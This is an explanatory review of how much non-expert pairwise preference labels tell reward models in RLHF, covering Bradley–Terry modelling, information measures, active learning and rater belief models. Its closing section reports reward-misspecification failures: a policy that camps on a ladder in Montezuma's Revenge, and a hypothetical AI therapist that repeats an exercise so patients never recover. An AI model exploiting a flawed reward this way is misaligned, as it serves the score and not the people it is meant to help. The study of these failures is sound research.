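# How informative non-expert pairwise preference labels are for training reward models

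## Pairwise labels, non-expert raters and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A person, called the rater, picks the better of two outputs, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Developers gather thousands of these labels and use them to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. They then train the original system, called the policy, to produce outputs with high scores.

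Many raters are non-experts, meaning contractors, crowdworkers or ordinary users without specialist knowledge of the task. They rarely learn what came of the answer they chose. How much a developer can learn from their choices depends on every step between the rater's glance at two answers and the trained system's behaviour. A single comparison can illustrate these steps.

### One comparison from start to finish

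Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a pair from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models' answers. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

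Write x for the prompt, A for the longer answer with Ramaphosa's name and B for the shorter one with Zuma's. The reward model is a function r, and r(x, A) is the score it gives to answer A as a reply to prompt x. (Engineers usually build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the final layer with one that returns a single number.) The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. It is the assumption that the probability of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

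P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. For example, if the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at −0.4, the difference is 1.4 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.80.

Training compares that prediction with the label. The loss for one label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

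loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The rater chose A, so the loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22. If the rater had chosen B, it would have been 1.62. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all labels. Each label pushes on the score difference with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, whether the rater knew the answer or guessed. A label for A therefore pushes the scores apart with force 0.20, and a label for B pushes them together with force 0.80. Four labels for A balance one for B, so when raters split four to one, the scores settle at a gap that predicts that split.

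Only differences count. Adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction, so a score of 1.0 means nothing by itself.

The last step uses the scores to train the policy. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with answer y, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability in a frozen copy from before this stage. Training looks for the policy whose answers have the highest average value of

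r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the frozen copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps outputs close to the kind the reward model saw in training. If A and B were the only possible answers and the frozen copy gave each of them half the time, the best policy would give A with probability σ(1.4 / β), which is 80% when β is 1 and 99.9% when β is 0.2. Because a preference held by 80% of raters can become a near-certainty in the trained system, it matters what those raters were responding to.

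### Why comparisons and not scores

A developer could instead ask raters for absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores. They reported this from experience and gave no figures. They did measure how well a network learns from each format when a program supplies error-free answers. On simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

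People can also recognise a good output that they could not produce. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert puts this first among the reasons for collecting preference data. It gives preference data an advantage over demonstrations, the older kind of training data, in which a person has to write the ideal answer.

One drawback of comparisons is that a bare choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. Some developers ask raters to grade how strongly they prefer an answer (early work on Anthropic's assistant Claude used an eight-point scale), but according to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the grades to chosen and rejected for the Bradley–Terry loss. Citing earlier work, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) add in *Position* that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

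### From handwriting samples to chat assistants

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to derive a scale from inconsistent choices. An observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting several times will not always pick the same one, and Thurstone used the share of judgments favouring one specimen to calculate its distance from the other. In his simplest case, an 80% share puts them about 1.2 units apart, where a unit is the spread of impressions that a single specimen makes. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952. Thurstone also extended his method from one observer to a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens, and pooled preference labels still depend on that condition.

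Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep learning. Their results are old and come from systems far simpler than today's, but the experiment remains the clearest demonstration that people without expertise can train a reward model. They aimed to teach simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the true reward, which is the game score or the formula that normally defines success. Contractors unfamiliar with the robot tasks watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered that the left was better, the right was better, the two were tied, or they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The reward model and the policy trained together as labels arrived, so raters kept seeing new behaviour.

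On eight robot tasks, training on 700 human labels per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The human labels ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as error-free labels computed from that reward, except on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant. There the human labels did better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour an upright robot. Results were weaker on Atari games, where 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 error-free ones. In Qbert, the policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers also gave the feedback for the much-cited backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, so it isn't evidence about non-experts.

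The team also changed the formula to allow for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

Stiennon and colleagues then turned to language, collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from labellers recruited through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms. In an earlier project, labellers had rated the final summaries highly but researchers had not. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers had thus learned to judge roughly as the researchers did, but this does not show that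 their judgments were correct.

Two 2022 papers trained reward models for general assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, made by 40 contractors hired through a screening test. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter assistant to GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Most of these raters had also supplied training labels, though a preliminary check with other labellers gave about the same result. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) drew about 80% of its data from roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers. The researchers assessed those workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and not on whether their choices agreed with anyone else's.

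### Three things a rater can lack

A rater can be uninformed because they lack subject knowledge. Someone who has never followed South African politics, for example, cannot tell Zuma from Ramaphosa. A rater can also lack time. A Johannesburg journalist who judges a comparison every four seconds may miss the name and notice only which answer is longer. A rater may also not see what happens after the asker gets the answer. Even with all afternoon to think, the journalist does not know whether the asker wanted the name for a quiz or a formal letter, or acted on it at all.

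These deficits call for different remedies. Training or reference material can give raters knowledge, and a larger budget can give them more time. Neither can reveal an outcome that has not happened yet, so even careful experts may still have to guess at consequences from their own beliefs.

The contractors of 2017 had all three deficits, but their labels still worked, in large part because of the instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the researchers told raters to look first at whether the centre of the body moved to the right, and to break ties by how high it was. Raters could do this by sight, without expertise. Not seeing the outcome did little harm either, because the true reward in these tasks builds up moment by moment, and each clip shows the part earned during it. The researchers also told raters to judge only events they saw in the clip, and removed from the robots'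 reward a penalty for large joint forces, which no viewer could have seen. The same approach doesn't work for advice about a contract or a rash, because most of what makes such advice good or bad lies outside the text on the screen.

### Who labels now

Little is publicly known about today's paid raters, including how many are generalists and how many are doctors, lawyers or programmers. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that the developers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Lambert's lecture, which refers to events of 2026, gives a fuller account from inside the field. Laboratories buy human labels from vendors, typically under contracts of around $500,000, and throw away much of the first batches while they settle on goals and methods.

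Users also provide labels. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and asked them to choose one, and other products collect a thumbs up or down. Visitors to Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, vote between the answers of two models. Arena now makes money from these comparisons, and Lambert reports annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months after it launched its service for companies.

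A language model can label pairs instead of a person, and Liu and colleagues treat this "AI feedback" as an established extension of RLHF. Lambert lists the right balance between human and AI feedback as an open question. Programs can also build labeled pairs, by ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, or an answer that follows the instruction "respond in all lowercase" above one that does not. When a program can check the result directly, developers can skip the reward model and use the check itself as the training signal, known as a verifiable reward.

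Human comparisons are still used for the remaining tasks, such as judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. Lambert describes preferences as what to use when there is no right answer. But the data also includes questions that have one, such as the question about South Africa's president. A person labeled that example by choosing between two paragraphs, so a single label combines the accuracy, length and politeness of each answer.

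### What the label is supposed to measure

Whether such a click is informative depends on the target, meaning what the developer wants it to measure. The target may be correctness, or which answer names the holder of the office. It may be usefulness, or which answer served the asker better once they had acted on it. Or it may be the rater's considered preference, which is what they would choose after enough thought, assuming people have a stable preference to report.

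In the 2017 experiment, a true reward existed, and the researchers could measure the trained policy against it. Chat assistants have no such reward, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the difficulty to the move from control problems, where a reward function usually defines a best behaviour, to human preferences, which define none. The formulas stayed much the same after this move.

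A label is informative about a target if the label would tend to change when the target changes. For example, a rater who knows nothing about South African politics but likes full, courteous answers with a caveat might compare a longer answer naming Ramaphosa with a shorter one naming Zuma. If she picks the longer answer 80% of the time, and does so equally often when the names are swapped, a developer who began at even odds on which answer was correct is still at even odds after seeing her label. The same label is good evidence of her considered preference, provided that she would still want the caveat after thinking it over, because a rater who found caveats tiresome would have chosen the shorter answer.

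Suppose the journalist replaces the first rater and has time to read. If he picks the longer answer 95% of the time when it has the right name and 10% of the time when it has the wrong one, then his picking it raises the developer's confidence that the name is right from 50% to about 90%. He may be hardly better than the first rater at judging usefulness. If the presidency has changed hands by the time the asker reads the answer, the name is wrong and only the advice to check helps, which neither rater could see from the screen.

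In the actual PRISM pair, the longer answer was also the correct one. The rater who knows nothing therefore has perfect accuracy, the share of labels that match the target, just by choosing the style she prefers. Her label is the same as the journalist's, so the reward model's training data doesn't show which of them based the choice on the name.

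## How much one comparison can tell

Identical labels can carry very different amounts of information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

### Bits about the order

Suppose the target is correctness, exactly one of the two answers is correct, and the developer has no idea which. She starts with one bit of uncertainty. The rater picks the correct answer with probability p, and does so equally often whether it is A or B, so p is the rater's accuracy. Once the developer sees the label, she can put probability p on the chosen answer being correct. The uncertainty she has left is

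H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information between the label and the true order is 1 − H(p) bits, where p is the rater's accuracy. It ranges from 0 bits for a rater who guesses at random to 1 bit for a rater who is always right. A label carries only about 0.03 bits at 60% accuracy, 0.19 at 75% and 0.53 at 90%. Near 50%, the information grows with the square of the rater's margin over chance, so a label at 75% accuracy carries more than six times as much as one at 60%. About 18 labels at 60% accuracy, each on a different pair, carry as much information as one label at 90%.

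The formula assumes that either answer is equally likely to be correct and that the rater's error rate is the same in both cases. The journalist's error rates differed slightly (5% when the longer answer was right, 10% when it was wrong), and the full calculation gives 0.62 bits for his label. The rater who picked the longer answer 80% of the time, whichever answer was correct, provides zero bits. Uninformative labels can still be accurate when the odds are uneven. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs, a rater who always picks it is 80% accurate, but her labels add no information beyond a word count.

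Raters with the same average accuracy can also provide different amounts of information, depending on how their errors are distributed across pairs. A rater who is 75% accurate on every pair provides 0.19 bits per label. A rater who knows the answer to half the pairs and guesses on the rest is also 75% accurate on average, but provides an average of 0.5 bits per label if the developer can tell which labels were guesses. This is one reason to ask raters how sure they are.

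Accuracy also depends on the pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that a rater orders two answers correctly with probability σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β is the rater's ability. They calculate that if one model writes both answers and their quality is normally distributed, raters get 67.5% of pairs right on average when β·Δ has a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% when it is 2. (The paper gives these figures for the spread of single answers, but the arithmetic fits the spread of the difference between two.) A developer can double the standard deviation of β·Δ by finding raters with twice the ability or by showing them answers that differ twice as much in quality.

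### Why agreement is not accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, so developers often report agreement instead. Two raters who are each correct with probability p, and whose errors are independent, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At 75% accuracy, the expected agreement is 62.5%. A developer can also use the formula to estimate accuracy from agreement. The 73% agreement among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study would make each of them 84% accurate (or 16%, which gives the same agreement). The 77% agreement between labellers and researchers would then make the labellers 90% accurate. That would be better than the people who trained them, so it is more likely that the formula's assumptions are wrong.

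Raters' errors can be correlated even when the raters share no bias. If every rater labels the easy half of the pairs correctly and guesses on the other half, accuracy is 75%. Two raters also agree on 75% of pairs, because they agree on all the easy pairs and, by chance, on half of the hard ones.

Shared error is more serious because agreement rates can't reveal it. Two raters who read carefully and are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, agree 82% of the time. Two raters who look only at length, each independently picking the longer answer 90% of the time, also agree 82% of the time. If the longer answer is correct in half the pairs, these raters are right only half the time, and their labels contain no information about correctness. Measuring agreement on more labels of the same kind won't distinguish them from the careful raters.

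Pairs for which the developer already knows the correct choice, called gold answers, will distinguish the careful readers from the length-followers. If the longer answer is correct in half of 100 such pairs, the careful readers would get about 90 right and the length-followers about 50. A carelessly built set in which the longer answer is always correct would not separate the two teams, because both would get about 90.

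Expert labels can cover questions with no known answer, but experts also make mistakes. If their errors are independent, a rater who is right 75% of the time will agree with an expert who is right 90% of the time on only 70% of comparisons, so agreement understates the rater's accuracy. If the expert also favours long answers, agreement will overstate the accuracy of a rater who picks answers by length. To measure whether an answer turned out to be useful, the developer needs later outcomes, such as whether the code ran or the asker's letter reached the right office. These arrive late, and for many answers nobody records them.

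### Information about the size of the gap

The policy trains on scores, so it matters how far apart they are as well as which is higher. From here on, p is the probability that a rater chooses A, and d is the score difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), so that p = σ(d) under the Bradley–Terry model. Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. The log-probability of the label is then

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

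Its slope with respect to d is y − p, which is the force with which a label pushes the scores. Fisher information is the average square of this slope, and measures how sharply a label can pin down d. Since y equals 1 with probability p, the average square is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome:

Fisher information about d = p(1 − p)

The curvature of the log-probability is the same quantity with the sign reversed. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes, the curvature does not depend on the label y. A developer with a rough estimate of p can therefore calculate how informative a label will be before paying for it.

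With n independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The table shows this error and the information about which answer is better, if we count the higher-scored answer as truly better and assume that either answer was equally likely to be better before labeling.

| Score difference | Chance of choosing the better answer | Bits about the order | Fisher information about the difference | Standard error after 100 labels |
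|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.01 | 1.0 (rough) |

When two responses are nearly tied, a label is least reliable about which one is better but most informative about the size of the gap, because the logistic curve is steepest at a tie. If the true gap in A's favor widens by 0.1, the share of raters choosing A rises by 2.5 percentage points near a tie, but by only 0.1 points when 99% already choose A. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the second case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Everyone can predict the result, so they learn little from it about how strong either player is.

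A single label on a near-tie is still close to a coin flip. Its information becomes usable only in bulk, and developers usually collect bulk across many pairs whose answers share features. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features φ, such as length or the presence of the right name. The Fisher information about the weights is then a matrix,

p(1 − p) · (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ

A label on a near-tie between two almost identical answers provides almost no information, because their features barely differ. A label is much more informative when the near-tie is between a curt answer with the right name and a courteous one with the wrong name, because it shows how much courtesy makes up for an error in raters' eyes.

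For the same reason, the best pairs for training are usually those where raters favor one answer but don't always pick it. In the simplest case, where the answers differ in one feature and the developer can choose by how much, a comparison gives the most information about that feature's weight when the scores differ by about 2.4. At that difference, raters pick the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time.

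### Choosing the pairs and the raters

Active learning uses these quantities to choose which pairs to label. The developer trains a reward model on a few labels, uses it to predict p for a large pool of unlabelled pairs, buys labels for the pairs expected to be most informative, and retrains.

Opinions differ on which pairs are promising. Entropy sampling picks pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50. Maximum-difference sampling picks pairs with the widest predicted gaps, on the assumption that they give more reliable supervision (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025).

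Entropy sampling can't distinguish between two kinds of 50% prediction. The model may assign high probability to an even split among raters, or it may assign equal probability to 90% of them preferring A and 90% preferring B. The entropy is one bit in both cases, but a label provides essentially no new information in the first and 0.53 bits in the second. BALD measures this information directly, as the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. This can require a lot of computation, and *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) ran its mutual-information method only on batches of at most 12 comparisons.

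D-optimal design is a related method that takes less computation. It adds up the information matrices of the comparisons in a batch and looks for the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty about the weights. Shen and colleagues tested it against entropy, maximum difference, a batch version of BALD and other rules, using answers from three open language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They applied it to the last layer of the reward model, where the score is a weighted sum. Reward models trained on D-optimal selections ranked answers better for the same number of labels and varied less between runs, and labelling small batches with frequent retraining helped further. However, an existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the test did not include human errors such as those caused by fatigue or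 a confident tone.

Choosing comparisons by how uncertain the model is has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out that this made results worse on some tasks. Their own method compares the strongest candidate with either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of losing to it is most uncertain. On a two-dimensional mathematical test function, an even mix of these two kinds of comparison needed the fewest comparisons overall.

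A developer can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each rater j a reliability β_j, so that the chance p of choosing A is σ(β_j·d), and select the pair and the rater together. The Fisher information about d is then β_j²·p(1 − p). On an exact tie, one label from a rater with reliability 2 gives as much information as four labels from raters with reliability 1. At a gap of 3, one label from the less reliable rater gives more information than four from the more reliable one. This is because the more reliable rater almost never makes a mistake at that gap, and in this model the size of the gap is inferred from how often raters make mistakes.

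### Where the choice model breaks

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It recommends hiring careless people for easy questions, which no sensible developer would do. This happens because it treats every mistake as a sign that the answers are close, when many mistakes are lapses of attention. Christiano and colleagues used a correction that assumes raters answer at random 10% of the time. With this correction, the information at a tie falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, but at a gap of 4.6 it falls to about a seventh of its uncorrected value, because most votes for the worse answer are then accidents.

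A rater's reliability also varies by subject. The journalist may be very good at judging answers about presidents but very bad at judging answers about rashes. Liu and colleagues report that many selection methods nevertheless treat a rater's expertise as constant across contexts. They also report that the local approximations behind optimal design have had little testing on deep networks.

The Bradley–Terry model also makes an assumption about where disagreement comes from. In one interpretation, described by Sun and colleagues, each answer has a fixed quality, and each rater adds a personal bias to it. The rater always picks the answer with the higher total. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, with a new difference drawn for every comparison. An 80% chance of preferring A then means that four in five raters would always choose A, so asking the same rater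 again would add no information. A shared preference for longer answers violates the assumption because it biases raters in the same direction.

Because of this, Fisher information no longer measures how much a label reveals about the target. The rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time gives labels with Fisher information of 0.16, the same as labels from well-informed raters who split four to one. In her case, the 0.16 describes how precisely her labels measure the scores behind her own choices, which reflect her taste for caveats. An active learner can use its whole labeling budget to measure that taste efficiently.

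Such a bias does the most damage when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose raters in effect add 0.5 to the score of the longer answer. If the longer answer is worse by 2.2, they choose it 15% of the time instead of 10%, so most raters still choose the better answer. If it is worse by only 0.2, they choose it 57% of the time, and extra labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. A rule that selects close pairs for labeling gives raters more pairs of this second kind.

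### When each answer appears only once

Even with the right choice model, preference data may not be enough. By 2024, Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*). Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward-model datasets typically have N/2, because each answer is compared only once. The pairs share no answers, so the data cannot place all the answers on a common scale.

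A reward model calculates every score from shared features, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, if quality varies smoothly with the features and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate. The differences between its scores also approach those that generated the choices, whether raters were judging correctness or length. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* proves a similar result for a Bayesian version in which earlier labels influence which pairs are labelled next, provided the chosen pairs keep adding information about every parameter.

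Learning is slower when the outcome of a comparison is nearly certain. If p is the probability that one option is preferred, an error in p produces an error in score roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large, so the same error matters about 25 times more at 99% than at a tie. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive guarantees for comparisons of whole sequences of behaviour. Their bound on accumulated losses grows with the square root of the worst-case value of 1/(p(1 − p)), so if some choices can be 99% certain, the bound is about five times as large as it would be for ties alone.

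The number of input dimensions is a bigger obstacle. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, find that the guaranteed squared error in the scores shrinks roughly as N^(−s/(D+2s)), where N is now the number of labels, D the number of input dimensions and s the smoothness of the true reward. With ten dimensions and a smoothness of 2, halving the guaranteed error takes 128 times as many labels. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model's internal representation, it takes 2^2050 times as many. The guarantee is useless at that scale, so reward models that work must rely on some simpler structure. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the representations are already close to linear in quality. For linear reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons, the error bounds in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's earlier *Principled Reinforcement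 Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) imply that twice the labels are enough to halve the squared error.

Luo and colleagues also show that a model learns to pick the best answer faster when raters clearly prefer it to the alternatives, since modest errors in the scores then don't change the winner. In a simulation, they replaced the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of pairs with random values between 40% and 60%, and the trained model chose worse answers as that share grew. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But the replacement probabilities were unrelated to the true scores, so the simulation is better evidence that meaningless labels do harm than that labels on closely matched answers do.

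Sun and colleagues tested close calls more directly. For each prompt, they scored ten answers with an existing reward model and had a simulated rater compare either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the output at all. The extreme pairs worked much better, and randomly drawn pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs. Developers who sample two answers and ask which is better are therefore probably collecting many near-ties between similar answers, which carry little information about either order or weights.

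To address this, they compared answers to different prompts, which widens the gaps between the answers being compared and puts more answers on a common scale. This helped most where answers to the same prompt were similar. But the simulated rater only had to subtract one number from another, whereas a person may struggle to judge whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre summary of a contract.

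## Judging without seeing the outcome

A simulated rater can look up the true quality of both answers, but a person sees only what is on the screen and has to guess the rest. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. One clip ends with the car heading straight for the wall. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip shows damage, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer it because they can guess that the car in the first is about to crash.

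Raters may also be unaware of things that have already happened, such as commands an assistant ran while installing software. Whether the missing information is about the past or the future, a rater's choice depends on both what she wants and what she believes, and the label doesn't record the two separately.

### What a rater might be adding up

Most of the theory deals with behaviour that unfolds in steps. At step t, the system is in state s_t and takes action a_t, which earns reward r(s_t, a_t) under the rater's goals. A clip of T steps ends in state s_T. Researchers have proposed several ways to score a clip, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into choice probabilities.

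The usual choice, which Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, is the partial return:

partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t), summed over the steps in the clip

Under a scoring rule that counts only what happens within each clip, any two clips from the middle of a chess game would tie, because only the result matters in chess.

Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead. Write V\*(s) for the total reward that perfect play would earn from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) for the total from taking action a first and playing perfectly after that. Then

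regret = Σ [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

A perfect clip has zero regret, each mistake adds what it costs, and raters tend to choose the clip with less.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

Here V(s_T) is the rater's own estimate of what will follow the clip. It has no asterisk because it may be wrong.

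A delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how the scores differ. A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose two three-move clips both start five moves from the goal. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the goal, picks up two coins and ends eight moves away. In clip B, it drives straight towards the goal and ends two moves away. Perfect play earns 45 points from the start, 42 from the end of A and 48 from the end of B.

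| Score the rater uses | Clip A (coins) | Clip B (closer to the goal) | Predicted share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 | 12% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return, correct forecast | 41 | 45 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return, false belief in a shortcut | 48 | 45 | 5% |

In the last row, the rater wants the same things as in the row above, but she wrongly believes that a tunnel where clip A ends leads to the goal in one move.

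Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a similar grid game. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. People evidently considered more than the rewards in the clip. But nothing in the game depended on chance, so regret was just the sum of the clip's rewards and the change in prospects from start to finish, with the sign reversed. The result therefore can't show whether people were judging the driver's decisions or the vehicle's position.

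Bootstrapped return and regret can rank the same behaviour differently when luck affects the outcome. In a second version of the delivery game, tunnels lead to random exits, and one exit has a sheep on it. A vehicle that comes out there loses 50 points and the game ends. A vehicle that enters a tunnel and emerges beside the goal has a high bootstrapped return, but it also has high regret if entering was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training and changes to the interface can move people towards one preference model or another.

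The regret model assumes that raters recognise perfect play when they see it, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less true of people with less expertise. The bootstrapped return model assumes only that raters have some expectation about what comes next.

Most of these differences disappear when the whole episode is a single chat answer, because there are no later steps to forecast. But a rater who thinks about how the person will use the answer still adds a forecast to her score, even if the developer's formula has no term for it.

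### Separating goals from beliefs

Suppose many raters share the false belief about the tunnel and choose clip A. A developer who fits a partial-return model will conclude that the raters like something about driving that way. A developer who assumes regret and knows the real map must explain why the raters did not treat the detour as a mistake, and the only explanation left is that the dead end is rewarding in itself.

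Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions, r for rewards and V for forecasts. V applies only to the state where a clip ends, and r applies to the steps before it. If raters like clips that end at the supposed tunnel but are indifferent to clips that pass through it, the tunnel's appeal shows up in V rather than r. The developer can then discard V and train the policy on r.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the rater's goals under certain conditions. A reward function must be able to express those goals, and the rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. The future she imagines can be wrong, but she must believe that a clip's effects on it are temporary. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover a rater who thinks a mistake's effects would be permanent, as she naturally might with some medical or legal advice.

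The test used two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. Even on this 25-square grid, it took about 15,000 comparisons of three-square clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and other squares 0.

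Learning was slower when the forecasts were large compared with the rewards. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the two forecasts then cancel. A developer can get this benefit without fitting V by asking raters to compare two routes to the same place. This is harder to do with advice, since two different answers usually leave the asker in different situations.

The separation also depends on how raters choose. If they judge decisions by regret and their beliefs about the environment are wrong, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals, because the false beliefs affect the score of every step and removing the last state doesn't remove them. Discarding V helps only if the policy can forecast better than the rater. When raters judge chess moves, the developer loses little by discarding a novice's V, but a grandmaster's V may be the most valuable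 part of the label.

### When a means earns its own reward

Developers who fit partial return mix V with r. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state environment to show that this can go badly wrong even when the rater's forecasts are perfect. The system starts in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it usually fails, but it sometimes reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the waiting state.

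Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. A policy that always moves then earns about 0.97 points per step on average. The worst policy reaches the stepping stone and stays there, losing a point at every step.

Now a rater who understands the environment perfectly compares single moves. She chooses by bootstrapped return, but the developer fits the reward model as if she chose by partial return. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. If the constant is set so that the waiting state scores 0, the stepping stone scores 97.1 and the goal 99.0. Training on these scores selects the worst policy, because standing on the stepping stone collects 97.1 at every step, while the cycle through the goal averages only 1.9.

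A much smaller error has the same effect. If the learned reward is correct except that the stepping stone scores 5 instead of −1, staying on it earns 5 per step and the cycle earns about 1. Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the environment, where the system can't return to the goal often and can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, the game ended once the player completed the level, and a policy trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Raters favour sessions in which the patient resists a compulsion for a minute, because this is a step towards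 recovery. A cured patient stops coming, so the highest-scoring therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

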